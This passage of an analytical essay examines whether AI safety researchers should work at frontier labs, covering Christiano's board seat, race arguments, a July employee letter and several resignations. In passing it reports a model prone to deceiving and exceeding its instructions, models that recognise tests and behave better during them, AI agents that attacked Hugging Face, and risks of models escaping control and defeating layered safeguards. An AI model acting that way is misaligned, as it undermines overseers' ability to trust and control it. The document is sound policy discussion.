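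Three weeks after Christiano joined, OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

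There is little reason to credit the new director with the cancelled release. Jain attributed it to the company's own test results, which could have led to the same decision whoever sat on the committee, and it is unclear whether the committee took part. OpenAI had also recently paused development of some models over similar concerns. Those pauses are in one way more encouraging than the cancelled release, because they show that the company will sometimes stop during development, which the committee's veto doesn't cover. They also show that management currently decides whether to pause at that stage.

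Jackson gives OpenAI credit for the cancellation but thinks no private company should make such decisions. The committee only partly addresses this complaint. Its members are directors of a charity and have no duty to maximise profit, but the public didn't choose them. The agreement lets California's attorney general hear about changes to the committee's powers but gives the state no say over particular models.

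### Christiano's call for a pause

Christiano became more alarmed during the autumn. In November he gave the Hinton Lectures, three talks in Toronto, and then an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). In the interview he put the chance of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, up from the 4% he had given for loss of control in September. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

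Christiano's main proposal was that labs stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said, as quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. His argument is about whether a lab will still be able to stop later, rather than the usual argument for a pause, which is that the next model might be dangerous.

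Suppose a lab finds a much better training method this year, and next year uses it to build a system that begins to escape its control. The lab would want to stop. But if a foreign government had stolen the method or the model by then, that government could continue, and the lab would be under great pressure to do the same. Each improvement made under weak security therefore makes a later slowdown harder. For this reason, Christiano considers the present course bad for American national security as well as for safety. On his account, a lab that races now could end up giving its lead to the rival it fears, which undercuts a common argument for racing.

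Some evidence supports the premise that security is weak. Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently reached internal messages or shared code at both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave them enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work. He thought proper security would take at least several months, and possibly six to twelve. If amateurs could get that far, a state intelligence service probably could too, and six to twelve months of work might not be enough to keep one out.

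He also told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly. He was talking about the field in general, but he sits on one of the few bodies whose job is to do both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as saying that finding out whether such systems are three, six or twelve months away is the "obvious top priority right now". A director on the safety committee can at least ask OpenAI's researchers that question and expect a better answer than an outsider would.

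Christiano conceded that few people share his view of a pause, but he thought one would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on it. If he is right, the people to persuade are a few thousand employees and their managers, which supports working close to them. His most visible contributions since September, however, have been lectures and a podcast appearance, neither of which requires a board seat. The seat probably did bring him a larger audience, since Constantin's headline identifies him by it.

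### The dispute over his appointment

The sharpest public criticism came from a former OpenAI safety researcher, who was "sad and disappointed" at the news. They wrote that affiliation with OpenAI had historically led people who work on AI safety, including Christiano and themselves, to behave with low integrity.

The objection was part of a broader complaint that AI companies have captured the field of AI safety. In the researcher's view, the field can't reliably improve the world until it learns to deal with opponents as well as technical problems, starting by talking honestly about what the companies are doing. The researcher took the appointment as a commitment by Christiano not to talk honestly about this. The researcher also resigned from Constellation, a centre in Berkeley where many AI safety groups work, on the grounds that Christiano's outlook had shaped its strategy more than anyone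 else's.

This criticism would apply even if Christiano improved several of OpenAI's decisions, because he could still do harm overall if his example drew other researchers to the companies or taught them to keep quiet about what they saw there. The formula above leaves out these effects, which are very hard to estimate.

One person replied that some thoughtful people should give up much of their freedom to speak publicly so that they can advise powerful organisations from within, while others should stay independent and say what they think. The same person thought Christiano had little of that freedom left to lose, because he had largely gone quiet in public when he joined the government. Someone else found it crazy that people should have to choose between having influence and speaking candidly, and that everyone took this for granted.

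Another reader called Christiano's role defensible but considered any technical work for OpenAI unethical, because the company would use the results to build more capable models. The distinction is reasonable, because an alignment researcher may find a technique that makes a model both easier to control and easier to sell, whereas a director who reviews safety decisions adds little to the company's technical progress. People who refuse lab jobs because they don't want to speed up the race can therefore accept an oversight post without contradicting themselves.

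This reader also trusted Christiano to resign and say why if the role turned out to be worthless. Public resignation matters because it is the only threat a director can carry out without winning a vote. It then emerged that Christiano had signed a non-disparagement agreement on leaving OpenAI in 2021 and had never mentioned it publicly. The reader saw this as a reason for concern but thought Christiano's explanation seemed reasonable.

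So far, the prediction that Christiano would keep quiet has not come true. Two months into the job, he told a large audience that frontier labs should immediately stop work they regard as central to their business, and he named OpenAI as one of two companies that intruders had recently entered. But he has mostly criticised the industry as a whole, or OpenAI and Anthropic together, and he didn't tell Patel what his fellow directors think of a pause. A harder test will come if the committee wants to stop something and the company goes ahead, because he would then have to choose between keeping his access and telling the public.

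### Ten people at a careless company

Most people worried about AI catastrophe will never be offered a board seat. Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025) makes a case for much more junior insiders. Shlegeris works on AI safety at the nonprofit Redwood Research, so he has no job at a lab to justify, and he bases his argument on an unflattering view of the lab that would employ them.

He imagines a company in a great hurry that claims to care about the risks of AI but doesn't take misalignment seriously. Ten of its employees do take it seriously, but they have little political capital and a small budget. They keep their jobs by making it easier for the company to let them work than to fire them. They can introduce only safety measures that are cheap and barely inconvenience anyone else, and they can't slow the company down or veto a release.

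Shlegeris thinks such a group could still substantially reduce the risk from that company if its members were thoughtful. "Ten is much better than zero," he writes, and he would like every major developer to have at least a few people like this. He reasons that a careless company may well be among those that build very powerful AI, perhaps as the leader. If it is, even the easiest precautions will be missing unless someone inside puts them in place, and the first few people to try will have the most left to do.

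For the same reason, Shlegeris usually advises worried employees against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, although it depends on their skills. He made an exception for Anthropic in early 2025, because so many people there would already try to introduce sensible safeguards that one more would add much less. He thought it might still be a good place to do research that other companies could use. Joe Carlsmith conceded that Anthropic might already have too many of the people who worry about AI safety, and by Shlegeris' argument, some of them might do more good at a less careful company with fewer safety researchers.

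Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that "approximately zero" useful measures can be adopted without making anyone's work harder, and that Shlegeris was probably underestimating how complicated these companies and their systems are. Even a simple monitor requires somebody to ask other teams for information and persuade them to change their code. Shah accepted that the group might manage to monitor the company's internal use of its models by checking the records afterwards instead of holding up the work. But he thought ten safety researchers picked at random would probably not accomplish much.

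They also disagreed about how much computing power the group would get. Shlegeris sometimes imagines it having 3% of the company's total. The commenter who had persuaded him to raise his figure to 3% noted that ten people among a thousand researchers would suggest only about 1%, but expected them to get more because some of their requests would be obviously reasonable. Shah started from 1% but guessed about 0.3%, because the group's work would be less useful to the company than its other researchers' work. He agreed that a team could do useful safety research with that much.

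Shah's objections make the ten less valuable, though not worthless, and their value depends heavily on who they are. One person who replied to him accepted that at least some of them would need unusual drive and political skill, which is close to Neel Nanda's description of the few people who can achieve something at a lab with little interest in safety. But the argument for the ten implies that people should join the labs where they are least likely to want to work. Shlegeris reports that most of the people he has talked to who left a lab over its lack of caution had found it very unpleasant to work there and thought they could do better research elsewhere. Carlsmith chose the lab where he felt more comfortable. If other worried researchers do the same, they will gather at the companies that need them least.

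## Staying in the race while asking for a slowdown

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, who helps to set the direction of OpenAI's research as its chief scientist, warn that AI could escape human control but are also making it more capable. Unlike a safety researcher or a board member, they can't say that other people at the company build the dangerous models. They justify their work with some form of the race argument, which is that other developers will build the technology anyway, so careful people should be at the front.

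### Amodei on why stopping won't work

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He reasons as follows:

1. The recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost emerges by itself from the right data and enough computing power.
2. If one company doesn't build it, others will do so nearly as fast.
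3. If every company in the democracies stopped or slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going.
4. Nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt on those countries, and AI is so valuable that he can't see how to talk them into one.

He proposes that companies in democracies compete under common laws and industry standards. He would deny autocracies advanced chips and the equipment to make them, which might delay them by a few years. The democracies could then use this lead to build AI more carefully and still finish first. He expects these measures to bring only a "slight moderation" in speed, and complains that American policymakers have largely rejected even these.

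If Amodei is right on all four points, Anthropic would achieve little by shutting down. But it does good by carrying on only if its presence at the front lowers the risk by more than its contribution to the race raises it. Amodei himself gives a reason to doubt this, writing that the worst AI companies can still be "a danger to everyone", however good the practices of the best. He thinks the only solution is legislation, so much of the benefit of having Anthropic in the race would have to come from its influence on lawmakers and rivals. He cites its support for two laws, passed in California and New York, that require AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices.

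Amodei is also more hopeful than many people who share his fears. He thinks "our odds are good" if people act decisively, and he rejects the view that catastrophe is inevitable, or even that it can be shown to be probable from first principles. In January he wanted stronger evidence of imminent danger before governments did anything drastic, though he saw a decent chance that they would eventually need to.

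### Pachocki on staying at the frontier

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki describes how OpenAI came to depend on scale. Around 2017 its researchers saw that several projects kept improving with more computing power, and the company sought far more of it than it had planned. They believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and to influence what AGI does to the world.

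He now makes the same case for recursive self-improvement. OpenAI directs its research towards it because he believes a lab can't stay at the frontier otherwise. But he stresses that he doesn't think greatly accelerating AI research is right for the field as a whole, especially in the short term.

Staying at the front of the race required a bigger computer in 2017, and in 2026 it requires automating AI research, the step that many pessimists fear most. Someone who accepts the race argument each time the requirement grows could end up building what they joined to prevent.

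Pachocki also gives a technical reason to stay close to the most capable models. Progress on alignment has usually come together with general progress in AI. For example, researchers could monitor a model's chain of thought only once models reasoned in words. A lab that fell far behind might find it harder to do useful alignment research. The same link makes it hard to improve safety without also improving capabilities.

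Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is defence against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best ones to secure critical infrastructure. He expects that defenders will later need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and to invent new kinds of protection. He warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness", and he calls racing ahead at all costs absurd for anyone who understands the stakes.

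Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds the defence argument circular because it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI. This criticism is too harsh if the threat comes from developers who would carry on whatever OpenAI did. It is fairer if the threat comes from the defender's own products, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were OpenAI's. Every lab can also use defence to justify speeding up, since it may have to defend against the other labs' best models.

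Pachocki also requires the defending AI to be aligned, which limits the argument further. A lab can't rely on a model for defence if the model might act against it, and he writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The need for defence therefore supports building stronger models only as fast as a lab can make them trustworthy. He more or less accepts this, writing that "scaling AI systems has to be constrained by our confidence in safety."

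He writes that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", and he hopes that voluntary slowdowns become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which he would like auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce. But "as needed" leaves the timing to OpenAI. The company had paused some training after the July attack, yet Kahn reports that days before the essay appeared it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk. It was also aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

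### The July letter

Many of their colleagues won't stop alone, but they want the means to slow down together. The best evidence is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that Amodei, Pachocki and more than a thousand other employees of AI companies signed. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

In their brief statement, the signers write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of capabilities accelerating beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They say society may need "the option to buy time", but every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. They ask the US government to back international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

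None of the signers promised to slow down or asked anyone else to do so yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from a third party.

akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employees accounted for 533, OpenAI's for 330, Google's for 191 and Meta's for 62. Willison gives a total of 1,324 in early August, and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, later put it at about 1,337 in *Import AI 467*.

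Only a small share of each company's staff signed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes a comparison with LinkedIn headcounts: by the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The headcounts are rough and include people in sales and recruitment, some of whom signed. Support was much stronger among senior staff, and the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Employees who didn't sign may have disagreed, had no opinion or never got round to it, so the percentages are a minimum for support.

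The signers included Evan Hubinger, Joe Carlsmith and Neel Nanda, who have all put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or higher. Jacob Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned. The text committed its signers to so little that a chief executive and a researcher about to quit his company could both sign it.

Signing was also fairly safe, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. A reader of Mowshowitz's post contrasted the statement with the 2023 letter OpenAI's staff wrote to bring Altman back, which worked because it put pressure on the company's leaders. In July 2026, employees were mostly agreeing with their managers and asking for help from a government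 that this reader thought unlikely to share control with international bodies.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, welcomed the statement but thought it too soft. It begins by saying that AI could bring a much better future but that this is "not guaranteed". Soares considered this a strange way to describe a dispute over whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like this about a bridge, he said, somebody would close it at once. Mowshowitz also wanted blunter language, but he thought the vagueness was deliberate and justified, because a call to "stop" would have put off many signers.

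The compromise makes the letter a more impressive show of agreement but less informative about what each signer believes. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could sign it, as could someone who puts it at 90%. The letter is evidence that many insiders take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how many of them think catastrophe is likely.

People can also support the request while doubting parts of the reasoning. In a later assessment, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. It said researchers understand much less about how far such automation would speed up AI and how dangerous it would be, but that the uncertainty still warrants some preparation.

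### What the signers wrote

By 28 July, 70 people had added public comments, which are more revealing than the statement. The table sorts them roughly by reason. Some comments count under more than one reason, and a few are too short to classify.

| Reason or reservation | Comments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research or society needs more time | About 23 | Ethan Perez, Anthropic, expects "problems we need more time to solve" |
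| Competition makes companies or countries take too much risk | About 21 | Jon Wolverton, Google, thinks labs are "constrained by competition" |
| The world should have a way to slow down before it needs one | About 17 | Jeremy Hadfield, Anthropic: "It's a no-brainer to have the option" |
| A slowdown could go wrong, or concentrate power | About 8 | Joseph Krisciunas, OpenAI, is "deeply wary" of how governments might use AI |
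| Developers should slow down now or soon | About 6 | Luke Bennett, Anthropic, sees "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down" |

Wildeford's impression that the signers didn't want a pause fits most of the comments. Hadfield, for instance, doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet. But a minority want more than the option to slow down. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, wrote that he felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a "near-future negotiated slowdown". He also worried that the world might not negotiate one fast enough.

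Pretraining produces the base model from which a company makes its products, so Clyde's job is capabilities work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, also does capabilities work. Joseph wrote that the models do more of his team's work every month, from writing code to designing experiments, and that this has greatly sped up the team's progress. He thought a rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society" and that it would be prudent to be able to slow down. Neither man can defend his job as an attempt to make someone else's models less dangerous, as a safety researcher might.

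Swante Scholz of Google came closest to criticising his employer. "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics," he wrote, adding that these make catastrophic or existential risks much more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Nate Kratzer of Meta, however, thought good outcomes were the most likely.

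Hardly anyone explained why they stayed. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that he had devoted his career to AI safety because highly capable AI could go very well or very badly, which explains why he works on AI safety but not why he does so at Google. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does." This may well be true of companies, but one engineer leaving Anthropic wouldn't stop the company, or make it fall behind unless the engineer was very hard to replace. To justify staying, an engineer in capabilities work needs to believe that Anthropic's position at the front makes the world safer and that their own work helps to keep it there. The signers may believe both, but we can't tell from their comments, which were meant to explain why they signed.

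### When every lab makes the same argument

The obvious objection to the race argument is that everyone in a race can use it. Anthropic can point to OpenAI, OpenAI can point to Google, and all of them can point to China. Each company that continues gives the others another reason to continue.

A company can believe it is safer than its rivals without deceiving itself. If two labs are careful and one is reckless, each careful lab is right to think itself safer than the average of its two rivals, and could reasonably fear that the frontier would be in worse hands if it left. The reckless lab probably thinks it is careful too. But the two careful labs are also racing each other, and both may take risks that neither would take alone.

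The usual reply is that if one lab stops by itself, the others will keep racing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in his comment on the letter that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". According to Nolan, experts think the labs want neutral, government-backed rules that would apply to every company at once and let outsiders verify that a slowdown was happening.

Axios describes the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, but the signers describe something more hopeful. Many of them seem to want their company to slow down if it could be sure that the others would too, which game theorists call an assurance game. The difference shows up in a simple example with two labs. Suppose that each lab values the possible outcomes as follows:

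- both slow down: 4
- it races while the other slows down: 3
- both race: 2
- it slows down while the other races: 0

Let *p* be the probability, in one lab's view, that its rival will slow down. For that lab, slowing down is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Slowing down is better only if 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above two-thirds. A lab that thinks its rival has a 50% chance of slowing down will keep racing, even though it would much prefer that both slow down.

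If racing against a slower rival is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* however confident the lab is that its rival will slow down. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone can't solve it. A slowdown would need penalties large enough to make racing unattractive.

Two comments on the letter make the most sense if the labs are in an assurance game. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Jeff Klingner of Google thought that people in China, the United States and the various labs could coordinate once they all saw that the others wanted to slow down. But a company's preferences may differ from its employees'. If a company stood to take over the market while its rivals held back, it could be in a prisoner's dilemma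 even if most of its researchers were not.

"We can't stop alone" is a good answer to people who want a lab to shut down tomorrow, but it doesn't explain why the lab can't go somewhat slower. A lab can delay a training run or withhold a model and still be in the race. Pachocki says OpenAI will do so when necessary, and Amodei wants democracies to use their lead over autocracies in much the same way.

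### Waiting for someone else to act

Anyone who says they would slow down if everyone else did has a reason to help bring that about. The letter was a start, but by September the labs, the federal government and state lawmakers were each looking to someone else to act. Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 8 September, "We can't pause", because China wouldn't. Four days earlier, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had called on the labs to immediately set up their own mutually agreed system for pacing development. In their letter, which the New York State Assembly (2026) published, they wrote that such coordinated efforts were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

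Schulman had also wanted the labs to start designing something voluntarily, before the government got involved. Competition law is one obstacle, because it can forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast they develop products. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI raised this problem when they signed.

Coordinating with China is harder, and the signers disagree about it. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought American labs could coordinate fairly easily but feared that an arms race with China would push everyone into taking terrible risks. Michael Thiessen of Google wrote that China had indicated a desire to work together on safety. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. In January Amodei saw no way to persuade authoritarian countries to stop, partly because nobody could enforce an agreement.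 In July he asked for help developing tools that might make one enforceable, so the letter is more consistent with his essay than it first appears.

New York State Assembly member Alex Bores doubts that the companies mean what they say. According to Axios, he wrote that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents.

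Pachocki suggests outside audits as one way to enforce shared safety standards. OpenAI may have had reasonable objections to particular bills, or preferred a single national rule to different rules in every state. But the race argument doesn't justify opposing a rule that would also bind OpenAI's competitors, because such a rule would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down.

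## Researchers who resigned

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter alongside Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki. Six weeks later, on 8 September 2026, he resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a long post on X. He agrees with those who stay that the danger is real and that competition drives the labs forward, but he doesn't accept that this justifies staying at the most careful lab.

### Coxon's two complaints

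Coxon, who is 27, worked on pretraining. According to Gizmodo, he joined OpenAI in 2023 and helped build GPT-4o. Philbrick (2026) writes in Slate's newsletter that he moved to Anthropic because it had a reputation for caring more about safety. He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

"Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. According to Nolan, he thought OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

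If the trouble at OpenAI is that people don't take the danger seriously, more employees who do, such as Buck Shlegeris's ten insiders, might help. At Anthropic, according to Coxon, the staff are already worried and the company races anyway, so one more worried recruit wouldn't change much. His complaint about Anthropic is therefore the more troubling one for a pessimist choosing where to work.

Coxon's sweeping complaint about OpenAI plainly doesn't apply to some of his former colleagues. David Clyde, who also works on pretraining, wrote in July that he felt "quite afraid". But only about 3% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter he was commenting on, so Coxon could still be right about the typical employee.

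### Why a careful lab might not stay careful

The day after he resigned, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He objected because he expected competitive pressure to lead to such compromises. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), or "skip steps in the oversight process".

This could happen to a company with good intentions. Suppose a careful lab is two months ahead of its nearest rival, which does almost no testing, and needs three months to test a new model thoroughly. It can finish the tests and fall a month behind, losing the position that was supposed to justify its existence, or it can drop a third of them and stay level, losing some of the care that was supposed to set it apart. The race argument holds only if the lab keeps both its position and its care.

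The testing is also getting harder. Coxon said that models knowing when they are being tested was once science fiction and is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than elsewhere, so a lab needs more elaborate tests to learn the same amount. If those tests take longer while the lab's lead stays the same or shrinks, the lab has to either give up more of its lead to finish them or skip more testing to keep its lead.

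None of this makes cut corners inevitable. A lab with a six-month lead could afford the three months, and one that slipped slightly behind might still do useful research and influence policy. Some testing can also go on while the model is still in training. Coxon's argument is only as strong as the pressure is large, and he gave Axios no example of a safety step that Anthropic had skipped. (A pretraining researcher who had been there for four months might not have known of one.)

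The public record supports him a little more than he claimed. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that in February, before Coxon arrived, Anthropic abandoned a unilateral commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out which safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. This is the kind of retreat that his argument predicts, although dropping a promise is different from skipping a test, and a company can have good reasons to revise a policy.

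Coxon also thinks people at the labs exaggerate the threat from their rivals. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which helped to justify pushing ahead. He is criticizing the race argument's main factual premise. In an assurance game, a lab that overrates its rival's recklessness will speed up unnecessarily, which gives the rival a good reason to speed up too.

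Outsiders can't easily tell whether the fear is excessive. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July letter, which suggests that each might be more willing to slow down than the other assumes. But a company can endorse a letter without giving anything up, and Coxon didn't say how he would distinguish paranoia from a correct assessment of a competitor.

Coxon also objects to private companies making this decision alone. Joe Carlsmith agrees, but took a job at Anthropic anyway. They disagree about what one employee should do about it. Carlsmith asks whether his own work lowers the risk, while Coxon decided he could no longer take part on the companies' terms.

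Coxon's warning was about what other people in the field believe. His interview with Axios doesn't include a probability of his own, and neither does Nolan's account of Coxon's post.

### His appeal to colleagues

Coxon ended with an appeal to researchers at the labs. "Should you put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'," he asked, or "take this moment to call for different conditions?" Nolan presents this as a call for other employees to follow Coxon's lead. But researchers could call for different conditions without resigning, as Evan Hubinger did when he publicly agreed with Coxon from inside a lab.

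Coxon's reasons for leaving apply most directly to people with jobs like his. Pretraining researchers make models more capable, so when one leaves, the company makes slightly slower progress until it finds a replacement. The effect may be tiny, especially if the replacement is nearly as good, but it at least slows a race that Coxon thinks is too fast.

A safety researcher who resigns may increase the risk. If Hubinger left Anthropic, the company would presumably go on training models, with one fewer experienced person looking for signs that the models were deceiving their developers. Coxon's argument would apply to Hubinger only if the company would ignore safety work when it became inconvenient, or if the work mainly helped the company go faster. The Next Web stresses that Coxon called the labs' safety work inadequate for the pressure it is under, not fake. Someone could just as well take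 that as a reason to do more of it.

Some safety staff have nevertheless left over the race itself. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a safety researcher at OpenAI, announced his departure in January 2025 and called the global race towards AGI a "very risky gamble". His case shows that objections to the race can persuade people who weren't building more capable models. Whether he was right to leave depends on what his work at OpenAI was achieving.

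By leaving, Coxon gained an audience that few employees get. Axios counted more than 115 million views of his post by the next day. He gave up his position at the lab, and The Next Web reports that he was leaving the industry altogether. Because his daily work was improving the models, he gained more than he lost, judged by his own view of the danger. A researcher with influence over safety decisions would give up more by leaving.

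### David Robinson and OpenAI's culture

David Robinson objected to how OpenAI works from day to day. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he announced that he had resigned after three and a half years. According to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, he had overseen the writing of safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the company's Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing for dangerous capabilities and guarding against them.

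Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", releasing a product, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable". His main example was the attack on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his conclusion that an environment which allows such incidents is "no place to grow artificial minds" that might outsmart people.

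Robinson is less hopeful about learning from failures than Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, but he doesn't say it never works. It evidently worked for OpenAI when a failure meant an embarrassing chatbot answer. He argues that a company can get used to learning this way and continue after the failures have become too severe to learn from.

Robinson wants AI companies to operate like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. If three safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all three will fail together only once in a thousand times. Robinson wrote that in all his time at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience of keeping planes in the air or reactors from melting down. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he added, as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety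 staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*.

This advice is most useful for failures like the one he describes, where hurried people leave a test environment less secure than they thought. It is less useful against a model that is trying to escape. The one-in-a-thousand figure holds only if the safeguards fail independently, and a capable agent could search for a single weakness that defeats all three. An airline engineer also cannot tell OpenAI how to give a model good values. Robinson recognises that this is a separate problem, and writes that the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "are coarse".

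"Perhaps I should have stayed and fought" for changes to staffing and culture, he wrote, but he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes, let alone make them. He concluded that much of the answer lies in stronger incentives from outside the company.

Neel Nanda argued that a safety team can achieve a lot at a lab because everyone else is too busy to look for missed opportunities. If Robinson is right, OpenAI's safety staff were too busy as well. Both accounts can be true, since Nanda was mostly describing particular safeguards that nobody opposes, whereas Robinson wanted the company to hire different people and launch products more slowly. A lab might readily add a monitor that its safety staff proposed but refuse their request to slow down launches.

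OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra that week. It also listed improvements to its security, training, monitoring and use of outside evaluators. These are worthwhile, but several look like responses to the summer's incidents, and Robinson was criticising the practice of responding to incidents. The cancelled release is better evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company acted on its own tests before the public had the model.

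Robinson's job at OpenAI was to explain the models and their risks to people outside the company, and he isn't a programmer. He says he arrived in 2023 sceptical of both the hype and the predictions of doom, but can no longer be sure that the arguments about catastrophe are wrong. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, found him more credible because he came from outside the circles that have long warned about AI, but wondered whether he had absorbed some of the company's assumptions in his three years there. Robinson's opinion carries less weight than Hubinger's on technical questions, such as how likely a model is to escape human control, but he is better placed to judge whether OpenAI's staff had time to be careful.

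Saying that a catastrophe can't be ruled out is a much weaker claim than putting its chance at 10%, and the accounts of Robinson's essay in Bot Mutiny and Japan Today contain no estimate. Robinson may not be a pessimist in the sense that Hubinger is, but someone who thinks the chance is 2% could have all the same objections to a careless company.

### Mrinank Sharma's letter

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter on X. "The world is in peril," he wrote, as quoted by ABC15. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he worried about "interconnected crises" beyond AI and felt constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". He planned to become "invisible" and study poetry.

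Sharma did safety work at the lab that many pessimists consider the most careful. He wrote that it had become hard to make sure the organisation's principles guided what it did. His account calls into question the hope that a company founded on worries about AI will act on them when doing so is difficult. Carlsmith had already expressed a similar doubt.

But the coverage of Sharma's letter mentions no decision that he thought wrong and no safeguard that Anthropic refused to adopt, so a reader can't check his complaint or tell how serious it is. It is also unclear how much his decision had to do with AI. Neither ABC15 nor Tech Brew reports an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Others who publicly left AI companies that week had quite different concerns. Zoë Hitzig, for instance, resigned from OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT.

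### Kokotajlo and Leike in 2024

The best-known earlier departures were from OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, quit in April 2024 and risked his equity to stay free to criticise the company. He had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. He told Fortune (2024) he thought OpenAI was "fairly close" to building AGI but not ready "to handle all that entails".

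Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI employees who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and said that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. If he was right, this undermines one of the main reasons for doing safety research at a lab, which is that insiders can study the most capable models and tell everyone else what they find. The argument could still hold at a company that let its researchers publish bad news.

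Daniel Kokotajlo is much more pessimistic than most of the people who stay. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%. After resigning, he started the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts of how AI will develop.

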